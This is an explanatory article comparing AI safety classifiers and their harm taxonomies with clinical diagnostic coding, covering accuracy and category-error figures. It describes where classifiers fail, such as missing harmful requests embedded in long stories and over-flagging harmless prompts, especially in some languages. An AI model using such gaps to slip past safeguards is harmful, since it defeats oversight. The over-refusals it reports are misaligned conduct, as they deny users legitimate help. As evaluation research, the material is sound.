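# Sorting free-text AI requests into policy categories, and what errors in clinical coding teach

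## How does a request become a category, and a medical record become a code?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, screen much of what people type into them. They usually use a safety classifier, a model that reads a request or a response and outputs a verdict, a harm category, or both. The classifier is often smaller than the model that answers. The categories come from a taxonomy, a fixed list of defined categories into which every item must fit. The company gives each category a rule, such as answer, restrict or block, that determines what the user gets back. A class of requests with such a rule is called a policy category.

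Hospitals have done something similar for decades. In clinical coding, a coder translates a written medical record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, now in its 11th revision. Those codes largely determine how much the hospital is paid for the patient's stay. Both tasks sort free text into a fixed list of categories, and later decisions are based on the label instead of the text. Researchers have extensively measured how often hospital codes are wrong, how much trained coders disagree, and how the codes shift when money depends on them. Request classifiers are much newer, so the hospital figures may help in guessing how these classifiers fail.

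### From a request to an answer

A user might type, "I'm a nurse on a medical ward. How much warfarin is too much for an adult, and what are the first signs of an overdose?" Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Nurses who give it need to know the answer, but someone planning to harm themselves could send the same message, and nothing in it proves that the writer is a nurse.

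The message first goes to the classifier. One example is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier that Meta publishes for other developers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints the whole template. The developer's software puts the task, the list of unsafe categories and the conversation into one prompt, with an instruction to assess only the last message. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" and a second line of category codes. On the model's page at NVIDIA, the sample input is a question about making a bomb, and the output is "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. A developer can check the user's message, the model's answer, or both. Checking the message catches unsafe requests before the model starts to answer, while checking the answer gives the model a chance to handle a bad request well and withholds the answer only if it is unsafe.

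A rule then determines what happens to the labelled request, and designs differ in the rules they use. *SHIELD* (2025), a system for models that take images as well as text, can block a request, forward it, or reframe it by steering the user towards safe educational material. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) can let a labelled request through. If a request suggests a risk of self-harm, the system triggers a handling instruction that informs the answering model of the detected intent. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI runs an additional automated check, which can slow the response, and then either lets the response continue or withholds it. The company notes that a user who encounters this check has not necessarily broken any policy.

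Anthropic also reroutes requests. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says that most declined requests come back with one of five category names: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to get the model's internal reasoning into the answer) and "general_harms". If the developer has switched on the default fallback, another Claude model that Anthropic recommends for that category then answers the request. Anthropic recommends no model for reasoning extraction, so those refusals stand. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that in the consumer apps, a blocked biology question may go to the model Opus 5 and a blocked question about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. The category also determines whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output. It charges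 in the biology, frontier-model and reasoning categories but not in the other two.

The category could matter more to the nurse than anything else in the exchange. A chatbot's rule for medical advice might be to answer and suggest asking a pharmacist, while its stricter rule for self-harm might be to give no figures and offer a crisis line. The nurse would then get a useful reply only if the chatbot classed the request as medical advice.

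### What a harm taxonomy looks like

Llama Guard's categories follow a taxonomy by MLCommons, a non-profit association. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0 of the association's safety benchmark, sets out 12 hazards in three groups. Physical hazards could injure someone. Nonphysical hazards are more likely to lead to crime or other damage to people and society. Contextual hazards, such as sexual content, are harmful in some settings and fine in others, and a developer can leave them out of a test where they don't apply.

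| Group | Hazards, with their Llama Guard 4 codes |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent Crimes (S1), Sex-Related Crimes (S3), Child Sexual Exploitation (S4), Indiscriminate Weapons (S9), Suicide & Self-Harm (S11) |
| Nonphysical | Non-Violent Crimes (S2), Defamation (S5), Privacy (S7), Intellectual Property (S8), Hate (S10) |
| Contextual | Specialized Advice (S6), Sexual Content (S12) |
| Outside the MLCommons twelve | Elections (S13), Code Interpreter Abuse (S14) |

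Each MLCommons definition separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Under Suicide and Self-Harm, a response may describe self-harm or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. MLCommons tells its annotators to judge the response, not the prompt. A developer who applies the same definitions to incoming messages therefore has to predict what kind of response the model would give if it complied.

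The warfarin question is close to two of these lines. An overdose threshold is information, which the self-harm definition permits, but it might also enable an attempt, which the definition forbids. MLCommons tells its annotators that generic knowledge of the sort a search engine would return is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent, but that a synthesised plan of action is not. Truly ambiguous content tends to count as benign. Under that guidance, a plain answer to the nurse is probably acceptable.

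The other line belongs to Specialized Advice, which covers medical matters. MLCommons accepts medical advice as long as the response carries a disclaimer and points to a professional. Meta's category has the same name, but its default description has no such exception and rules out any content that "contains specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". The same answer, with its disclaimer and referral, is therefore acceptable under MLCommons's definition but violates S6 under a literal reading of Meta's.

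### From a medical record to a payment

Suppose a man arrives in hospital bleeding after taking too much warfarin. A clinician treats him and writes up the stay. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) examined French intensive care units, where such a record ran to between 1,000 and 2,000 words, or two to three typed pages. A coder then reads the record and picks the codes. The coder may be a trained administrator or, as in those French units, the treating doctor. In the United States, the rulebook is the 121-page *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), published by CMS (the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans) and NCHS (the national health statistics centre). It describes coding as a joint effort between clinician and coder, and calls for a review of the entire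 record.

ICD codes form a tree. Misset and colleagues give acute renal failure as an example. The letter N stands for diseases of the genital and urinary system, N17 stands for acute renal failure, and a fourth character gives the mechanism, so N170 means tubular necrosis and N171 means cortical necrosis. They say the 10th revision has around 52,000 codes.

The American version adds further characters. For the bleeding man's problem, CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* lists T45511D for accidental poisoning by anticoagulants, T45512D for intentional self-harm, T45513D for assault and T45514D for undetermined cause. Two more codes cover an adverse effect of the drug and taking too little of it. The final D marks a subsequent encounter, and the sixth character separates the cases, including by whether anybody meant harm, which the nurse's message leaves open. The coder has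 notes from people who met the patient. If they could not tell either, the coder can use the code for undetermined cause, which has no equivalent in Llama Guard.

Software next sorts the whole stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a class of hospital stays that Medicare pays at one rate. The group depends mostly on the main diagnosis. MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2024), a primer from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists 346 base groups in the 2026 system. Most of them split into two or three according to whether the patient also had a complication or a second illness, for a total of 772. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly its patients are compared with the average. Medicare multiplies a base rate, adjusted for local costs, by that weight, according to CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*.

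At a hypothetical base rate of $7,000, a hospital receives $6,300 for a patient in a group with a weight of 0.9. If the same illness with a major complication has a weight of 1.5, the hospital receives $10,500, so one additional code can be worth $4,200. This difference makes it tempting to upcode, which means recording codes that pay more than the patient's condition warrants.

Diagnosis codes help determine both the DRG, which sets the price of one hospital stay, and the risk score, which sets the price of covering a person. Many older Americans get their Medicare cover through a private insurer, and Medicare pays the insurer a sum for each member that depends on this score, which also takes into account the member's other characteristics. If the average member scores 1.0, a member whose diagnoses raise the score to 1.3 brings in 30% more before other adjustments.

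### How the two tasks differ

The person who writes a request usually wants something from the system that will judge it, and can reword the request and try again. The hospital that employs a clinician has a stake in how a medical record is coded, but the clinician has a professional duty to keep the record accurate and writes it partly for colleagues who will treat the same patient.

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, while the ICD has some 52,000 codes. Larger harm taxonomies exist, but they are still far less detailed than the ICD. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents, partly because a category such as privacy violation means different things on social media and in a personnel department.

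The two tasks differ just as much in the time available. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) reports that fixed rules take 0.1 milliseconds to check the actions of an AI agent, a model that operates software tools, and that a small language model takes about 800 milliseconds. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter on what programmers send to AI coding assistants, gives its classifier ten seconds by default and blocks the message if the classifier takes longer. A hospital coder has pages to read and can ask the clinician questions.

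Perhaps the most important difference is that an auditor checking a medical code can reopen the patient's chart months later, with its laboratory results and nursing notes, while someone checking a request's label often has only the message. Anthropic has this problem in cybersecurity, where a hired tester and a criminal may use the same exploit, and context distinguishes them: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.

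Developers have partial substitutes for a chart. OpenAI considers an account's recent activity. It also vets security professionals through its Trusted Access programme, and those it approves meet fewer classifier refusals. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover files, search results and memory as well as the latest message. The nurse's account may contain none of this, which leaves only the claim to be a nurse.

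### Why developers sort first

One reason to sort requests into categories, rather than have one capable model judge each request on its merits, is consistency. If two people ask for the same kind of thing, a category with a fixed rule should give them the same treatment, provided the classifier labels both requests correctly. A shared list of categories also makes different products comparable. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) adopts the MLCommons hazards on the grounds that verdicts from a home-made taxonomy cannot be compared across systems.

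Categories also let a developer apply a blunt rule in one area without affecting the rest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would turn away legitimate biologists, but it judged the possible misuse catastrophic and wanted to release the model for everything else.

A sorting system can also record the reason for each decision. In *Route Before Response* (2026), a design for customer-service software, the system checks a proposed action against an ordered list of rules and records which rule determined the result. If no prohibition matches, a named default rule allows the action, so an engineer who replays the case later can find an explicit reason for the permission. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) argue in *AEGIS2.0* that a safe/unsafe verdict alone is not enough in production, because the system usually has to tell the user why a request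 was blocked. Anthropic's Fable 5 at first moved some requests about building AI to a weaker model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that after customers complained, the company made the switch visible and said that flagged API requests would return a reason.

Speed is a weaker argument for using categories. Looking up a rule takes almost no time, but the time saved comes mainly from using a small classifier, which could return a plain yes or no just as fast.

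### Texts that fit two categories, or none

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presented an early taxonomy whose categories were meant to be mutually exclusive. But *AILuminate* acknowledges that a response endorsing violence against a particular race belongs under both hate and violent crimes. The benchmark's scoring for individual hazards nevertheless treats each unsafe response as belonging only to the category assigned to its prompt.

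Llama Guard avoids the forced choice by listing several codes, but the rule table must then turn them into a single response. *SHIELD* resolves such conflicts by applying the most severe response. It blocks hate speech and reframes misinformation, so it blocks a text that counts as both. Under this rule, if the nurse's request were labeled both Specialized Advice and Suicide & Self-Harm, it would always get the self-harm response. Choosing the strictest response is defensible for dangerous material, but a classifier that adds a second category in doubtful cases will then make the whole system stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

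A classification scheme needs a default for texts that fit no category. Anthropic's refusals carry an empty category field when no named category applies. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators an "Other" label with space for a written description, and later turned those descriptions into nine additional categories. They also offered a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases, which a developer can choose to block or allow. That label would suit the warfarin question well, but the developer would still have to decide whether to block it.

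The ICD has residual codes too. "Other" codes are for conditions that the record describes but the list lacks, and "unspecified" codes are for records that give too little detail. This distinction is useful because it shows whether the gap is in the taxonomy or the text. The ICD also handles overlap more easily than a rule table does, because a patient can have many codes at once; the average in the French database was 4.6. The difficulty comes later, when all of a patient's codes have to be reduced to one DRG.

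In both systems, information left out of the label has no further effect. A rule that takes only "S11" as its input gives the same result for two messages with that label, even if only one begins "I'm a nurse".

### How to measure errors and agreement

Measuring accuracy requires reference labels, which are treated as correct and usually come from an expert, an auditor or a vote. In a set of 1,000 requests, for example, 100 might have the reference label "harmful". A classifier might flag 80 of those and mistakenly flag 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

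| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of truly harmful requests that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of truly harmless requests that it passes | 810 / 900 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of flagged requests that are truly harmful | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.59 |

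Papers on classifiers often report the false-positive rate instead of specificity. This rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 10% here. F1 is popular because it combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high. It does not count the harmless requests that the classifier correctly passes.

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, and it needs no reference label. Suppose two people each label 100 requests. Both flag the same 20, both pass the same 60, and they split on the other 20, with each of them flagging 10 that the other passes. They agree on 80%. But each flags 30 requests in all, so if they had labelled at random at those rates they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

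κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the scale Misset and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", which makes an 80% agreement rate seem less impressive.

Accuracy figures for a safe/unsafe verdict do not include category errors, in which an item is assigned to a category other than the one in its reference label. These errors matter wherever the category determines which rule applies. If 30 of the 80 correctly flagged requests had the wrong code, sensitivity would still be 80%, but 30 people could get the wrong treatment. The MLCommons annotators' labels do not reveal these errors either, because annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under some hazard and need not say which. In hospital coding, too, the effect of an error depends on what the code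 determines. A wrong fourth character may leave the patient in the same DRG and the payment unchanged, while a wrong main diagnosis can change the payment for the entire stay.

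## How do safety classifiers assign categories, and how often are they wrong?

Safety classifiers differ mainly in how they get their definition of a category. Llama Guard learns its categories from labelled examples, GLiGuard receives short descriptions of them with every message, HaloGuard learns from examples that another model generated for training, and gpt-oss-safeguard works from a complete written policy each time. Their published error rates mostly concern the safe/unsafe verdict. Far fewer tests check whether the classifier also chose the right category, and classifiers do considerably worse on those tests.

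### Llama Guard: a language model trained on one taxonomy

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and many later classifiers follow its pattern. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Meta trained such a model further on conversations with safety labels, until its most probable output after a harmful conversation was "unsafe" followed by the code of the violated category. For the warfarin question, the most probable output might be "safe", or "unsafe" followed by "S11".

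Because the categories are part of the prompt, a developer can edit them without retraining the model, but the training examples all followed Meta's own list. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers of this kind remain largely tied to the taxonomy they were trained on, whatever the prompt contains.

A developer can also use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and block only messages that score above a threshold. Kang and colleagues caution that there is no clear evidence that these scores are calibrated, so a score of 80% may not mean that 80% of the messages with that score are harmful.

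The design is slow without specialised hardware because the model has billions of parameters and produces its answer word by word. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. One takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, while Llama Guard 3 takes seconds. Another raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. But models trained this way probably also reproduce many of the original's category errors.

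### GLiGuard: descriptions of the labels go in with the text

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder, a model that converts a whole text into lists of numbers in one pass, instead of generating text word by word. It has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Llama Guard 4.

The input begins with the questions the developer wants answered and the possible labels for each. For the nurse, it might list "safe" and "unsafe" under one heading, and "self-harm and suicide", "regulated advice" and a dozen other harms under the next. The warfarin question comes after these lists. Each label has a marker in front of it. The encoder lets each part of the input influence every other part, so the numbers it computes at the marker for "self-harm and suicide" reflect both that label and the nurse's words. A small network turns those numbers into a score for the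 label, and the score into a probability.

GLiGuard returns the more probable of the two labels as its verdict. For the harm categories, it gives each label its own probability and returns every label that reaches 0.5, or the most probable one if none does. One of the options is "benign", so harmless messages can also be labelled.

A fixed rule then combines the answers. If GLiGuard returns any harm category other than "benign", the message counts as unsafe, even when the separate verdict was "safe". Zaratiana and colleagues found that this rule raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, because the category labels caught prompts that the verdict had missed. The rule lowered F1 by 4.0 points on a moderation dataset from OpenAI with more borderline material. A wrong category can therefore cause a harmless request to be blocked, as well as select the wrong policy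 rule.

On the same graphics processor, GLiGuard processed a short text in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter language model took 426. The category labels are the weaker part of GLiGuard's design. People labelled the training data as safe or unsafe, but GPT-4.1 assigned the harm categories. It gave each unsafe text only one category, although GLiGuard can return several. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the category training weak, and they publish no accuracy figure for the categories. They also leave to future work how well GLiGuard handles a different set of labels.

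### HaloGuard: examples written to order from rules

HaloGuard starts from a rulebook that its developers at Astroware AI call a constitution. The term and the method come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the rulebook has 29 policies on harmful requests and 17 on ordinary harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a list of words that legitimate requests also use and a list of the legitimate requests most easily mistaken for it. Arson, for example, shares the word "accelerant" with fire investigation.

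Language models then write the training examples. For each harmful subcategory, they write harmful requests and matching harmless ones, which share the topic and much of the vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. If an arsonist and an investigator both ask about accelerants, the classifier can't tell their requests apart by that word and has to use another cue, ideally the purpose of the request. Of the approximately 1.26 million examples, about 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to something harmful, and 17% are everyday requests.

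The classifier trained on these examples is a small language model that comes in two sizes. It takes only the user's message as input and outputs one of 75 labels with a confidence score. Each label combines a verdict with a policy category and has its own threshold, so a developer can flag a possible bioweapons request at low confidence and a possible medical-advice request only at high confidence. Because the rules are not in the prompt, adding a new one requires new examples and retraining.

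Twins should help with many questions about medicines, because a clinician who asks about overdose symptoms often words the question differently from someone who wants to cause an overdose. But paired training can't teach a classifier a difference that is missing from the text, as it is from the nurse's message.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: a model that works from any policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two classifiers that anyone can download. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it with the text to be judged. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then returns a label.

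A change to the policy takes effect with the next message, without retraining. A hospital that runs a chatbot for its staff could add a rule that questions about dangerous doses count as medical advice unless the writer expresses a wish to harm someone. The model could apply the rule to the nurse's question the same day.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole policy and reason about it for every message. OpenAI has a similar in-house model, Safety Reasoner, and uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to send to it. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if it finds unsafe content. OpenAI says a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for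 complex risks.

The written reasoning seems useful for auditing a decision, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the developer's policy.

### How often is the verdict wrong?

How often classifiers are wrong depends heavily on the test. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, on three sets of prompts. SimpleSafetyTests contains unambiguous safety probes. OpenAI's moderation set, from 2022, includes harder cases. ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to an open-source chatbot.

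| Classifier | SimpleSafetyTests | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 98.0 | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| GLiGuard | 97.7 | 69.0 | Not reported |
| HaloGuard (0.8 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Not reported | 82.9 | 79.3 |

The rows come from different reports and are only roughly comparable. OpenAI tested its model with its own policies on a dataset it had built. HaloGuard's developers used the training portion of ToxicChat as a source of realistic phrasing, which may have made the test portion easier. The differences between columns are more informative. Llama Guard 4 makes almost no mistakes on obvious prompts but many on real conversations, so neither score can be treated as its overall error rate.

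F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier tends to miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. Across seven English-language benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, although its developers dispute many of the benchmark labels behind those misses. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in a multilingual evaluation, the same model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian and related languages. The developers attribute the higher rates to limited training data in those languages. A user who asks the warfarin question in Tamil may therefore be much more likely to get a refusal than one who asks it in English.

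Zaratiana and colleagues manually reviewed GLiGuard's mistakes and found that single words triggered many of the false alarms. GLiGuard labelled "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge", and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It tended to miss harmful requests set inside a long story, such as a novel about a programmer who finds a security hole.

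One example from Zaratiana and colleagues is close to the nurse's question. The benchmark labels "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe, but GLiGuard flagged it as violence. They defend the flag, and they may be right. But the question could just as easily concern suicide, and a response written under a violence rule would not normally include a crisis line.

### How the verdict varies from one category to another

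An average score over a whole benchmark can hide a category that the classifier hardly recognises. Kang and colleagues designed POLY-GUARD to expose such gaps. A software agent collected safety policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and GPT-4o helped extract more than 1,000 rules from them. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that break a given rule. Further prompting produced a harmless counterpart to each example, on the same topic but within the rule.

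The resulting collection contains more than 100,000 statements, questions, instructions and conversations in eight fields, including finance, law and social media, split evenly between harmful and harmless examples. Kang and colleagues ran 19 classifiers on it, including four generations of Llama Guard and commercial products from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the 19 classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which covers posing as someone else. These scores measure the classifiers' verdicts on the examples in each category, so they don't count cases where a classifier assigned the wrong category.

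Part of the gap probably comes from what the taxonomies contain. Llama Guard 4 has a category for hate but none for impersonation. Its taxonomy can also miss much of a whole field. The model reached an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity but only 5.3% on examples drawn from the EU AI Act, which bans practices such as subliminal manipulation that the model's categories don't include. A developer who relies on a classifier therefore needs to check that its taxonomy covers the relevant harms, because a good average score is no evidence that it does.

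Kang and colleagues also found that precision was consistently higher than recall. On social media content, precision averaged 0.701 and recall 0.479. A single classifier with these scores, given 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, would catch 48 of the harmful ones, miss 52, and wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless ones. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward missing harm rather than raising false alarms. The bias is not universal, since HaloGuard has the opposite problem in Tamil, and it also depends on thresholds that a developer can adjust.

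Context helps classifiers somewhat. In cybersecurity, 13 of the 14 classifiers that performed well enough to compare did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, and in programming 12 of 14 did. Unlike the nurse's single message, a conversation gives the classifier more evidence about what the user wants, and in these tests it could also include a reply from the chatbot.

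### Why several correct judgements are harder than one

A chatbot company usually has more than one policy. If it checks a message against rules on self-harm, medical advice, privacy and so on, every judgement needs to be right, because any mistake can trigger the wrong response.

In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels for every policy. Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2% of items correct, followed by the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model at 46.3%, the smaller one at 43.6%, and OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%.

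These figures look terrible beside F1 scores of around 80%, but much of the difference comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a model judges eight policies, is right 90% of the time on each, and makes its errors independently. The chance that all eight judgements are right is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

or 43%. OpenAI does not state how many policies each item involved. If it was eight, then 46.3% would correspond to about 91% accuracy per policy. In practice a confusing message is likely to cause several errors at once, which makes the true relation looser than this.

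The base model from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5% on the internal test, which is about 87% per policy, again assuming eight policies. An improvement of just four percentage points per policy would be enough to raise the share of fully correct items from a third to nearly half. On the 2022 moderation set, the two models differed by only 2.5 points of F1.

### Rules that depend on other rules

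The calculation above treats policies as separate questions, but real policies often refer to each other. For example, MLCommons accepts medical advice only if the response includes a disclaimer and a referral. SafePyramid, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether classifiers can follow such connections. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies for each, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. For each policy, the classifier must list exactly the rules that the conversation violates.

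At the lowest level, every rule stands alone. The next level adds exceptions, which can cancel a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot explains how to use a named person's social media posts and fails to say that this is not legal advice. This would break a basic rule, but the user is under pressure from an editor and a deadline, and an exception for that situation cancels the rule. The exception requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot does not do this, so it violates the exception instead. A classifier that reported the basic rule would correctly detect a violation but name the wrong rule.

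The highest level rewrites the policy in invented terms that a model can understand only from the policy's definitions, so the model cannot rely on a general sense of what is harmful. The table shows the percentage of the time that each model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
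| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Longer policies explain some of the decline. The average policy has 16 rules at the lowest level and 29 at the next. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% at the lowest level and 35.3% at the next would both require about 96% accuracy on individual rules, so the additional rules could account for its entire drop between those levels. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives 94% and then 87%, so the exceptions and conditions do seem to make it less accurate.

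In the version of the test shown in the table's last row, the researchers gave the model one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised around it. Its score on rules with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This suggests that the model can apply a single rule reasonably well but has more trouble working out which parts of a long policy bear on each other. A developer could organise the policy this way in advance, but the model would then have to make about 29 judgements per conversation instead of one.

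Zhang and colleagues examined individual errors and found that models often reacted to a phrase without checking its context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a forbidden claim as the chatbot's own even when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. When a policy had exceptions, the models tended to apply one because a single phrase seemed to match, missing other details that ruled it out. GLiGuard, which is hundreds of times smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, made a simpler version of the same mistake with "charge".

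The scores are hard to interpret as failure rates because the reference labels may contain errors and Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people do on the task. The labels came from a majority vote of three language models, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. Exact matching is very sensitive to label errors. With 29 rules, if 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would match the full list in only about 75% of cases. The models tested were among the strongest available in mid-2026, and newer ones may score higher.

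### How often is the category wrong?

A developer who attaches a different rule to each category would benefit most from a published confusion matrix, a table that shows, for every true category, how many items the classifier put into each of the others. Such tables are scarce. The paper on GLiGuard and OpenAI's report contain none, and HaloGuard's developers reduce its 75 labels to safe or unsafe before they score it on public benchmarks.

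*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) is an exception. It presents a classifier for text and images and publishes a confusion matrix for 3,900 examples that belong to some harm category. The classifier chose the right category from 15 options for 2,990 of them, or 76.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on the same task, so scores in the seventies do not seem to be peculiar to one small model.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. The classifier was right on 88% of the examples of risky financial practices but only 53% of those involving false beliefs. The two most common mix-ups were unfair content labelled as toxic content (26 cases) and fraud labelled as a violation of personal property (25 cases). The categories in each pair are close in meaning, and a developer might well treat them alike, in which case the user would never notice the error. But these mix-ups made up only 51 of the 910 errors. The rest were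 scattered over many other pairs, so merging a few similar categories would leave most of the errors in place.

Category errors add to errors in the verdict. If a classifier caught 90% of harmful requests and assigned 77% of those to the right category, only 69% of harmful requests would receive the response the developer intended.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error, because they scored the same classifiers on both. They combined 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every example first, and human annotators decided the 38% where the models disagreed on the verdict or the category. More than a third of the harmful examples were given two or more categories.

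The table shows results for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google. The category score is the average of the F1 scores for the individual categories.

| Classifier | Test material | Verdict F1 (%) | Category F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | Seven of the datasets | 69.9 | 3.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, as released | Seven of the datasets | 75.6 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | Same datasets as its training | 90.5 | 68.8 |
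| ShieldGemma 9B, retrained | Same datasets as its training | 90.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | Two datasets it had not seen | 66.1 | 28.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, retrained | Two datasets it had not seen | 65.6 | 24.5 |

The scores in the first two rows mostly reflect a mismatch of taxonomies. Meta and Google trained these classifiers on other categories, so Llama Guard 3's score of 3.9% is weak evidence of how well it performs on its own categories. The score does suggest that such a classifier can't adopt a new taxonomy without more training.

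Even after retraining removes the mismatch, category F1 is about 20 points below verdict F1. The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who runs a chatbot, since real users don't write like the training data. On two unfamiliar datasets, including ToxicChat, category F1 fell below 30%. That average weights rare and common categories equally. When all decisions are pooled, which gives common categories more weight, Llama Guard 3 scores 46.4%, which is still poor.

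Mo and colleagues suspected that one model has trouble learning 15 boundaries at once. They built a system in which a first model selects which of five specialist classifiers to run on a message. Its largest version reached a category F1 of 71.0% on familiar datasets and 30.4% on unfamiliar ones. These scores are only slightly better than those of the single classifiers, so the number of boundaries each must learn is probably not the main cause of their errors.

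A shortage of training examples may be a more important cause of error than mismatched taxonomies. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories, partly because there was too little public data on some hazards to train on. They found that giving rare categories more weight in training was the only step that made a decisive difference. Among the existing classifiers they compared on the seven categories, Llama Guard 3 had the highest average F1, at just 0.517. Mismatched taxonomies can't explain much of that result, because Llama Guard 3 already uses categories based on the MLCommons hazards.

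People also find it harder to classify a problem than to notice one. In *HINTBench* (2026), people and models examine records of AI agents, find the steps where something went wrong, and say what type of rule each step broke. These records differ from chat requests, but the benchmark scores the same answers with and without the type. People reached an F1 of 89.6% for finding the steps and 73.2% when the type also had to be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 58.2% to 36.1%. The human score dropped by 16 points even though the list of types was short, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the categories themselves.

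## How often are clinical codes wrong, and where do the errors enter?

Auditors have checked hospital codes against medical records since the 1970s and have reported error rates from almost zero to about 80%. The rates vary so much mostly because auditors counted errors differently. Some checked only the main diagnosis while others checked every code, and some required an exact match while others accepted a near one. In several audits, roughly a fifth to a quarter of main diagnosis codes were wrong. Many of these errors start before a coder chooses a code, in what the patient mentions, what the doctor concludes or what the record leaves out.

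### From the patient to the code

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) follows a diagnosis through a hospital stay and lists the possible errors at each step. One example is a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain that can be a warning of a stroke.

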